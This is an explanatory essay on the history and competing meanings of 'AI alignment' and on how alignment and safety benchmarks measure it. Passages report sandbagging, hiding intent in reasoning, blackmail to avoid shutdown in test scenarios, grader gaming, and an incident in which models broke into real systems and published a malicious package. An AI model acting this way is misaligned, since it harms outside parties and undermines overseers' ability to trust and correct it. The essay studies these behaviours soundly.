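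OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes how the company trained its GPT-3 language model to follow instructions. In a passage that Jha and colleagues quote, the researchers write that large language models can produce text that is false, toxic or unhelpful, and add, "In other words, these models are not aligned with their users."

Under Christiano's definition, a false answer does not show that a system is misaligned, because the system might be trying to help but not know enough. Under Soares and Fallenstein's, GPT-3 was not the kind of system that could be aligned or misaligned. The InstructGPT team judged alignment by the quality of the output, whatever had caused it. Christiano co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so this was not simply a product team borrowing a word from outside researchers.

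The researchers cautioned that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not with human values in any broader sense (quoted in Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*). Another passage had referred to "users" instead of "labelers and researchers", presumably because the company had ratings only from the second group.

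| Version | What about the system | Aligned with what |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2014 to 2015 | The utility function of any decision-making machine | Human values |
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | The goals of a smarter-than-human system, and how reliably it pursues them | Human interests |
| Christiano, 2018 | What the system is trying to do | What its operator wants |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | The text a language model produces | Its users, in practice the preferences of labellers and researchers |

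Researchers had used much the same training method before under other names. Christiano and colleagues published an early version in 2017 as learning from "human preferences". Stiennon and colleagues used it to produce better summaries, and their instructions to raters were about what makes a summary "good". The method evidently did not depend on the word "alignment", but the word gave a technique for making summaries better and chatbots more helpful the same name as the effort to prevent a catastrophe.

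Others soon extended the word further. By 2023 Kirk and colleagues were describing "alignment-tuning" as a stage in building a language model. Jha and colleagues cite papers on aligning an image model so that it writes accurate captions, and one on aligning a language model by reducing its hallucinations. Some critics suspect that companies benefit from this broader usage. Smart and colleagues quote Dai's 2025 complaint that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise". That may well be true, but the similar training of summarisers suggests that companies would have done the product development anyway.

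### What counting the word can show

A keyword count might be expected to show when the new meaning took over. Language Log gives one, based on Google search results for research publications containing "alignment" in any sense:

| Years | Results for "alignment" |
|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 1,080,000 |
| 2010–2014 | 1,220,000 |
| 2015–2019 | 1,200,000 |
| 2020–2024 | 967,000 |

The count fell by about a fifth during the years when AI alignment became famous. Geneticists align DNA sequences, engineers align lenses and managers align departments, so papers about AI are a small part of the total, and the count is almost useless for tracking them.

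Sorting papers by subject, as the survey that tracked hallucination did, works better. That survey found that the share of papers about difficulties with alignment doubled in 2023, but this measures only how much research there was. To find out how the meaning shifted, someone would have to read a sample of papers from each year and record which system each paper discussed aligning, and to what target. Until then, the evidence for the shift is a series of prominent texts, which can show that a meaning was available but not how many people adopted it.

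### Three meanings now in use

Jha and colleagues group current uses under three ideals.

| Ideal | What about AI | Aligned with what | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that people can measure | The developer's intentions | A chatbot invents a citation |
| Social judiciousness | Systems as people actually use them | A moral standard from outside | A video site's recommendations spread addiction |
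| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very capable future systems | Goals that do not lead to a takeover | A system hides its aims until nobody can stop it |

The recommendation system shows how task reliability and social judiciousness differ. If the developer wanted clicks and the system maximises clicks, it is perfectly reliable, and it causes harm by doing what the developer intended. In social judiciousness, the thing to align includes the company, the users and the setting as well as the program. Researchers who study bias or misinformation do not always call their subject alignment, though some now speak of "thick", "socioaffective" or "decolonial" alignment.

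Jha and colleagues define takeover avoidance more broadly than the name suggests. They call a system misaligned in this sense if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". That would also cover a simple program that a thief built to empty bank accounts, though nobody expects such a program to take over. Their discussion makes clear that they mean systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes.

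### When fewer hallucinations might be a risk

Their main example of a conflict involves hallucination, the other contested term in this history. Making a model hallucinate less clearly improves task reliability, since a false answer falls short of a competent one. It usually improves social judiciousness too, because the model spreads less misinformation.

Somebody who fears a takeover by a highly competent system with the wrong goals might hesitate over a model with a more accurate picture of the world. Such a model may also have a more accurate picture of its own situation, including when developers are testing it and how they monitor it. If it had hidden aims, it could use this knowledge to behave well only under observation, or to "sandbag", which means deliberately doing badly on a test so that its developers underestimate it. On this view, the improvement is welcome only if the laboratory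 also adds safeguards against such behaviour.

Each step is possible, but the argument depends on how the laboratory reduced the hallucinations. A model can make fewer false statements by learning more facts, by searching the web or by abstaining more often. The first two make it more capable. Abstaining adds no knowledge of the world, and a model that admits when it doesn't know something is probably easier to supervise. It may need a better sense of its own limits, but that kind of self-knowledge is very different from knowing how to deceive an auditor. So only some ways of reducing hallucinations conflict with takeover avoidance.

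Nobody in this argument has measured how often methods that reduce hallucination also improve a model's ability to scheme. Jha and colleagues themselves list this as a question for future research.

Jha and colleagues also cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, models trained for difficult reasoning, which hallucinated more than the company's GPT-4.5 on a test of questions about people. They treat this as progress on what developers want from a model and a step back on what developers want to avoid. But the models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that better reasoning caused the extra errors.

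### Do the priorities compete?

Jha and colleagues conclude that the three ideals compete, but they partly accept the objection that the ideals mostly converge because a model that deceives its users is bad by any of the three. Filtering dangerous or biased material out of the training data, for instance, might help prevent both takeover and social harm while only slightly reducing the model's ability. Tests by outside evaluators might also serve everyone.

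On testing, they answer that an auditor could check whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the pressing concern was demographic bias, or the other way round. That could happen, but it would be a mistake in choosing tests, and an auditor with enough time can run both.

They also argue that no single ideal can unite the three if something that advances one sets back another, and compare them to "red all over" and "green all over". That is too strong. A drug can lower a patient's blood pressure and damage their kidneys, but doctors conclude from this that treatment involves trade-offs, not that there are two incompatible ideals of health.

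A better example, which they mention only briefly, is training a model so that the reasoning it writes out before answering never looks objectionable. Users will like the result, so it counts as an improvement in task reliability. But OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that such training can lead a model "to hide its intent", which makes it harder to catch a dangerous plan by reading the reasoning. This conflict is supported by an experiment, unlike the one about hallucination, which depends on a chain of possibilities.

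So the ideals do conflict in some cases, but neither side has counted how often. Jha and colleagues say that people who believe in broad convergence need to give a positive argument for it, but by the same standard they need to give one for the claim that competition is typical. They also want researchers to name the system and the target they have in mind, and to tell policymakers that the meanings differ, since even the EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing them. This adds a sentence or two per paper and is worth doing even if conflicts are rare.

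### Is the word empty?

Kirk and colleagues make a harsher charge than vagueness when they compare "alignment" to an empty signifier, an idea they took from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. In Laclau's account, different groups rally behind such a word, and whichever is strong enough then gives it its own meaning and presents that meaning as everybody's. In AI, the worry is that the preferences of American companies and the people they hire will pass for human values.

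Kirk and colleagues identify a team's unstated choices by asking whether it collects ratings on a general idea or on named traits, and whether it defines these terms for raters or lets raters interpret them.

| | General idea, such as "good" or "better" | Named traits, such as "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| The team defines it | Raters judge which summary is "good", with detailed guidance on what that means | Google's raters judge safety by rules based on the company's AI Principles |
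| The raters interpret it | Internet users vote for the "better" of two chatbot answers | Anthropic's crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" mean |

All of these can count as alignment data. A model trained on Google's ratings would learn a company's policy, while one trained on the public votes would learn the tastes of the website's visitors. Kirk and colleagues point out that when raters are left free to decide, a few American crowdworkers often end up deciding for everyone, even though this approach sounds more democratic. In the vaguest case they found, researchers asked raters how far a text was "aligned" with human values such as morality, without defining those values.

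The charge is fair to that study, but "empty" seems the wrong word for the others. Each team trained its model towards a fairly definite target, and the problem is that the targets differ. Kirk and colleagues also expect people to agree about extreme cases. Almost any rater would mark down a model for encouraging murder, whatever the instructions say, and a word that reliably excludes some behaviour has some content. "Ambiguous" would be a better description, and a less sinister one, because people can be ambiguous without trying to gain power over anyone.

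Defenders of the broad word can also argue that its breadth may have allowed people with different aims to work together. The call for a special track on AI alignment at AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of a large AI conference, lists topics that include the control of superintelligence, security against malicious users, government regulation, and ways for affected communities to help decide which values AI systems follow, as quoted on Language Log. It is hard to imagine one committee inviting all of this under the name "friendly AI". The history of InstructGPT also fits this argument, since researchers with long-term worries and a company with a product to improve developed the same method.

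A shared programme shows only that people submitted papers to the same place. They may not have read each other's work. The InstructGPT researchers also had their method before they called it alignment. The word may have made cooperation easier, or it may have been a convenient label for cooperation that would have happened anyway. A good test would be whether researchers who study social harm and those who study AI takeover cite each other more after they begin to share the term.

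People also disagree about what to do next. In *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, Grietzer (2024) argued that the concept creates bias and confusion. The essay drew on Jha's unpublished notes and led towards the 2026 paper. A reader of the copy on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, replied that there was no better alternative and that writers should specify what they mean. Jha and colleagues have since taken a similar position, recommending qualified terms such as "preference alignment" without asking anyone to give up the word.

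### Whose values, and what is a value?

The philosopher Iason Gabriel had raised the political question in a 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. Gabriel distinguished aligning a system with a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if better informed, their interests, or moral values. These can conflict. A smoker who asks for cigarettes, for example, may wish not to want them. Because people disagree about morality, Gabriel thought the main task was to find fair principles that people with different beliefs could accept, rather than to discover the one true morality. Kirk and colleagues took their question of whose view counts from Gabriel.

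Six years later, Smart and colleagues checked whether papers on value alignment answer it. They began with four heavily cited papers, including InstructGPT, searched for later work on "value alignment" that cites them, and sorted the 576 results by number of citations. They kept 94 papers, and at least two people read each one.

| What the papers do | Share of papers | How often two readers agreed |
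|---|---|---|
| Do not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Use preferences to stand for values | 82% | 86% |
| Do not say which people's values they mean | 91% | 80% |
| Treat values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

Some of these results are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement between readers of around 85%, but the figures in their table average about 70%. The readers agreed barely more often than chance would predict on whether a paper treats values as unchanging, so the 53% means little. They did not agree very reliably even on whether a paper defines values, perhaps because one reader might count a passing remark as a definition and another might not.

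The choice of starting papers also affects the result. All four are about training models on human preferences, so it isn't surprising that most papers citing them use preferences too. Starting from Soares and Fallenstein would have led to a different set of papers. The study is good evidence about alignment as a training step but weaker evidence about the rest of the field.

Leaving alignment undefined is also not necessarily a mistake. If alignment means that a system tries to do what its operator wants, a researcher can study it without a theory of human values, just as an employment agency can look for honest assistants without knowing what their employers will ask of them. Smart and colleagues quote a statement in a 2023 OpenAI paper that there is "No need to solve human values" before aligning a model that could do research. They treat this statement as avoiding the question, but it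 follows from a narrower definition. The criticism is much stronger against a paper that promises alignment with human values and then reports which of two answers some unidentified raters preferred. Only 29 of the 94 papers report how many people did the rating, and the number is usually below 100.

Smart and colleagues also give an example of the word affecting a decision outside research. They report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed the models were value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated. If that was the stated reason, it is better evidence of the word's influence than the publication counts, although the Parliament might have accepted "safe" or "trustworthy" just as readily.

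In some of the 94 papers, researchers who find human judgements too slow, expensive or unreliable ask another language model to choose the better answer, or use simulated humans. A few describe models that achieve "self-alignment" without outside help. Many of the judging models learned from human ratings, so people still have an indirect influence, but the new model in such a study is directly aligned with another model's output.

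## What is measured under the name of alignment

A laboratory that calls its new model better aligned usually has a test score in mind. One common kind comes from showing people two answers and asking which they prefer. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. In the standard formula,

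Expected share of votes for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, uses a language model as the judge instead of voters.

These preference tests are used as a proxy for alignment in the InstructGPT sense, meaning agreement with what users want. They don't record why a rater preferred an answer. Kirk and colleagues note that raters may take shortcuts, such as favouring an answer for its length. A rater who can't recognise a false answer may reward it, and people outside the conversation have no vote even if the answer harms them.

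Other tests score specific traits, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, raters can pick the more helpful of two answers, which again gives a preference rate. A harmlessness score is often the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. This score covers one part of social judiciousness, misuse by the user. It does not count needless refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, much like one that always abstains on a test of hallucination.

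A refusal rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request and how much harm an answer would do. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass rates of this sort. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. They suggest multiplying the share of requests a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, that gives:

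| Kind of request | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column follows the paper's formula, which doesn't produce the figures in the paper's own table for violence (about 11,500) and sexual content (about 1,200). The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800. The exposure estimate also leaves out severity, and one answer about self-harm could easily matter more than hundreds of sexual ones.

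Truthfulness tests measure whether a model's statements match the world, which is one part of task reliability. The best known, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. It does not measure honesty, which is whether a statement matches what the speaker believes. A model that had learned a wrong date and repeated it would be honest but not truthful.

The tests closest to measuring takeover avoidance give a model a chance to gain something by misbehaving. In one set from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an AI in a fictional office can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Tests for gaming the grader give the model a task it can't solve honestly and count how often it cheats. These tests don't measure behaviour outside the test. A model may behave better because it recognises a test, or worse because it treats the scene as fiction.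 Jha and colleagues call such measures "alignment proxies" and ask researchers to distinguish them from the ideal.

### The safetywashing study

The main attempt to find out what these scores measure is by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They use the title word for presenting an improvement in general ability as an improvement in safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions.
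2. Find the weighted combination of those scores along which the models differ most (the first principal component). It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculate how well the two rankings agree (Spearman's correlation). A figure of 100% means the same order, and −100% the reverse.

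Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. They treated correlations below 40% as low, and the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Property named | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
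| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Supervision of AI stronger than its supervisors | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Robustness to tricky or altered text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Lack of bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
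| Ethical conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks examined rose with capability. Scores on the two benchmarks labelled "alignment" correlated with the ability tests about as strongly as those tests correlated with one another. This isn't very surprising, because more capable models give more helpful answers. The result on the weapons benchmark is close to true by definition, since a model loses points on it for answering technical questions correctly.

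The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of property. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues tested how closely two standard measures of calibration track accuracy. Root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5%, because it adds the square of that error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. A developer using the Brier score could therefore report better "calibration" just by training a more accurate model.

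Ren and colleagues conclude that the highly correlated benchmarks mostly measure capability, and that researchers should define AI safety as the goals empirically separable from it. The first conclusion goes slightly beyond what the correlations show. Skilled drivers have fewer crashes, so a count of crashes will correlate with skill, but it is still a measure of safety. Likewise, a more capable model may really repeat fewer misconceptions. The correlations support a narrower recommendation in the paper, that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that improvements in capability won't solve anyway.

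"Safetywashing" offers less evidence on whether the labels misled anyone. Its best example is a version of the bias test BBQ in which the text supplies the answer. BBQ's creators included this version as an ordinary reading exercise for comparison, and its scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety metric. That is a clear misuse of a label, but it is a single case, and nobody has shown how much research effort shifted towards preference tests because of the word "alignment".

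### Later tests of the same idea

Chatbots have since become agents, which use tools and carry out tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with two knowledge tests. Capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 and shrank to −0.16 when they enlarged the group to 40 models, though the uncertainty around the second figure is wide enough to include the first. Its correlation with resisting jailbreaks was +0.08, then +0.34 in the larger group, whereas Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations. The two studies used different models and attacks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do suggest that a benchmark's correlation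 with capability isn't fixed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in agents, also describes gains in capability and safety as only partially correlated.

Wang and colleagues found a more basic problem, which is that a model can score well on one safety test and badly on another. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, where a model reads records of agents at work and labels them safe or unsafe, it labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the ability to complete the tasks.

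R-Judge's headline score has a fault of its own. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, that comes to 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell the two kinds of record apart to some extent.

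A single benchmark can also mix several properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public set of tests that reports one overall score. On three of its four datasets about refusing harmful requests, the average pass rate was 92% to 94%, so these datasets barely distinguished between models. In the fourth, HarmBench, 100 of the 400 requests ask for copyrighted text.

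HarmBench appears to measure more than one tendency to refuse. Stewart and colleagues set aside a fifth of the results for 81 models and tried to predict them from facts about each request, such as its difficulty, and numbers describing each model. Their best version with one number per model had an error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322. Using separate numbers for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and copyright requests reduced the error to 0.258. Two models with the same HarmBench score might therefore fail in different ways, with one too readily copying out a novel and the other too readily helping with a cyberattack.

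### Raising the score without changing the behaviour

Researchers can test more directly whether a score tracks a property by raising the score and then looking for the property elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, done at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4. The score came from fictional scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model initially gave in to the temptation 22% of the time.

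Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The rate at which the model gave in on the test fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with almost three times as much of this material. But training so close to the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which cover other situations. The researchers warn that such training can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment", because the model stops failing the test while most of its misalignment remains.

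The researchers then tried material much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice rather than facing temptation itself. This matched the best earlier test result with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on the audits. A low misalignment rate can therefore mean quite different things depending on how the developer achieved it, which the rate alone doesn't show.

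These were experiments on older models at one company, and the audits are themselves tests scored by language models. However, a released model showed a similar pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitation scenarios, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training material.

### How Anthropic decided that its models were misaligned

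In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the three incidents known by then as closer to operational failures, mainly because models had written that the internet they could see was simulated. By September, the evidence about why the models acted as they did had changed, though the damage in those three cases had not, and the company had decided that the behaviour was misaligned.

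The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers tested the model's stated belief in several ways:

- They showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so in about 1% of its steps.
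- They replayed the moment before it committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned that possibility in 88% of replays instead of about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45%.
- They inserted a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it.

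Anthropic named two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. "Misaligned" here meant that a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and continued when it might do harm. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise, so these incidents don't fit the idea of a system with secret aims. The models followed their task, but pursued it too hard. Critics of Christiano's definition had worried about this kind of borderline case.

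Anthropic's pre-release tests had not warned of misalignment this severe. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

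The company has since added a simulated version of the incident to its tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that something about the situation was fake. The test is useful for comparing models, but it can't establish what any of them would do to a system it believed was real.

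### Can anyone infer misalignment from a bad outcome?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that people shift between two senses of "misaligned". A system is misaligned in the first sense if it departs from a target somebody has specified, and in the second if it causes harm. The shift is easy because "what the developer intended" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected result or a result the developer would have approved of. If nobody settles which of these counts before the system acts, people can call almost any harm unintended afterwards, and misalignment becomes an explanation for every failure.

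Großmann gives the example of an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would count as aligned if judged by what people knew and wanted then. If Transformers later did severe harm to society, a test based on consequences would classify the same act as misaligned, and the result would depend on how many years one waited. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known at the time. Harm is also an unreliable sign of misalignment, because an aligned system can cause it by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

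This criticism is right about outcomes, but it mostly doesn't apply to Anthropic's assessment, which was not based on the damage alone. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in reports on earlier models. The point about intentions applies better, because none of the instructions in the four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission. In replays of one moment, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. This fell to about 23% when the target's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator explicitly prohibited it. Some of what Anthropic calls recklessness could equally be called Anthropic's failure to say what it wanted, though a careful human tester would have asked before breaking into a real company.

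The best reply to Großmann is that developers can set the target in advance by publishing it. Some already train their models to follow a Model Spec or constitution, a document that sets out the intended behaviour (Li, Wichers et al., 2026). In Li, Wichers and colleagues' experiments, two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which specification their earlier training documents had discussed. Such a document can therefore shape a model as well as describe it. If the document is dated, outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with the text instead of asking the developer afterwards what it intended.

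Großmann accepts much of this and recommends judging alignment against targets fixed beforehand. The remaining objection is that people disagree about values and change them, so a model could follow its published specification perfectly and still do things that many people reasonably oppose. This is an objection to the choice of target, and it doesn't make the test circular as long as everyone understands "aligned" to mean aligned with that document.

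Vagueness is a bigger practical problem. A rule against harming outsiders doesn't settle how much evidence a model needs before it must treat a system as real, which was the main question about Mythos 5. Developers could reduce the vagueness by publishing worked cases with the rules, including some with mixed evidence, and by stating the right action in each before they run the test.

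## Alignment, safety and ethics as labels that divide researchers

A model can follow its developer's published rules exactly and still hurt somebody. People in different professions disagree about whether to call such a model unsafe, misaligned or both, because they have different views of how safety and alignment are related.

Many AI researchers treat alignment as one part of safety. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), an early statistical survey of the field, divides AI safety into technical work, ethics and policy, and puts value alignment under technical work. Khlaaf (2023) rejects this arrangement in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, drawing on system-safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards in systems such as aircraft and power stations.

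Khlaaf treats alignment as a kind of system requirement, a statement of what people want a system to do, and safety as preventing the system from harming people, property or the environment. A system can meet all its requirements and still cause such harm. Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car that must be in the correct lane before a turn. A safety engineer adds the condition that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply. Without that condition, the car could meet the requirement by forcing a motorcyclist off the road.

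Two cases help to test whether either property includes the other:

| Case | Aligned with the developer's intentions? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| A car takes the correct lane and forces a motorcyclist off the road | Yes, if the developer asked only for the correct lane | No |
| A model would sabotage its developer if it could, but it has no network access and people check all its output | No | Yes, as long as the containment works |

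So a system can have either property without the other. Calling the car misaligned because its developer surely also wanted it not to hurt anyone would widen the target after the accident, which is what Großmann objected to. Khlaaf also points out that a system with well-meant specifications can create hazards nobody thought of, so somebody still has to look for them.

The claim that alignment is part of safety makes more sense when it is about research. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines a simple definition under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. Alignment research with that aim would qualify, unlike training a chatbot to write better emails. Khlaaf can therefore be right about alignment and safety as properties even if the usual view is right about them as research fields. Khlaaf also argues that confusing the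 two properties has allowed developers to "abdicate safety". That may be true, but it is a claim about how companies behave, which definitions can't establish.

The simple definition would also bring much of AI ethics into AI safety, because people who study biased hiring software are trying to reduce a harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Khlaaf does not seem bothered by the overlap, and uses biased text from a language model as an example of an ordinary hazard, rating its severity and likelihood like any other. If one method can handle both subjects, the definitions alone do not explain why the researchers see themselves as two groups.

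### The people who gathered around AI safety

Part of the explanation is social. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes several overlapping groups that began to form in the early 2000s. Their members were interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a key moral priority). According to the paper, these groups merged into an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

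Four activities hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* there and finds forums where people debate how AI will shape the future. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers that other forum members post. People like this student now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas reach well beyond its own forums.

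On this account, the community's ideas and friendships came before its current vocabulary. Yudkowsky still called the aim "friendly AI" in the 2000s, so the word "alignment" cannot have brought the first members together, though it may have helped later ones find them. Ahmed and colleagues chose to study this community in depth rather than the AI ethics community, so their paper can't show whether ethics researchers recruit and persuade one another in much the same way.

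### What papers on AI safety study

Published research on AI safety is much more varied than this history suggests. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work and followed references from 11 influential papers. They narrowed almost 2,800 results to 383 papers by reading them, then sorted the papers by the risk each addressed.

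The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when some training data is mislabeled. The next largest groups covered, in order, systems that people cannot properly monitor or interpret, badly specified systems, and failures to control an agent's goals. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained the papers on machines that rewrite themselves, resist correction or threaten humanity.

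Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that it is a mistake to equate AI safety with preventing extinction. They worry that doing so will put off researchers with other motives, give the public a false impression, and make people who doubt the extinction scenarios resist safety measures in general.

Their evidence for the field's breadth is good, but their search terms influenced the proportions of topics they found. They searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", so research on robustness was bound to be well represented, although they excluded papers that gave no safety-related motive. They also left out the forums and most of the preprints in which the community described by Ahmed and colleagues does much of its work. The two studies are compatible because one follows a group of people and the other examines a collection of mostly peer-reviewed papers.

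A broad definition also makes growth hard to measure. Juric and colleagues counted papers from 1985 to 2019 and found that the number rose markedly after 2015, with interpretability contributing the most. Papers on AI ethics became much more common from about 2010, while hardly any work on AI policy appeared before 2018. But the count probably includes many researchers who did not think of their work as AI safety. "Decision trees" was a keyword on 1,017 of the papers and "fuzzy systems" on 929, and the journal with the most papers on technical safety was *Expert Systems with Applications*.

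In the published version of their co-authorship study, Roytburg and Miller report a more recent count from twelve AI conferences, with 510 papers on AI safety or ethics in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024, about 3.7 times as many. (The figure for 2025 is 1,275, but it leaves out two of the largest conferences.) These numbers can't extend the earlier curve because the definitions are different. Neither count is adjusted for the growth of AI research as a whole.

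### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the main evidence that safety and ethics researchers form separate communities. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

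Each paper then received a score:

Score = safety keywords matched ÷ all safety and ethics keywords matched

Papers that scored 1 counted as pure safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and those in between as mixed. Authors received labels in the same way from their combined papers, and the author network included only people with at least two papers.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
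|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with two or more papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the co-authorship links between researchers in this network stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. If people had kept the same number of links but chosen their co-authors at random, only about half of the links would have done so. Roytburg and Miller call the result a "schism" and say that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one side.

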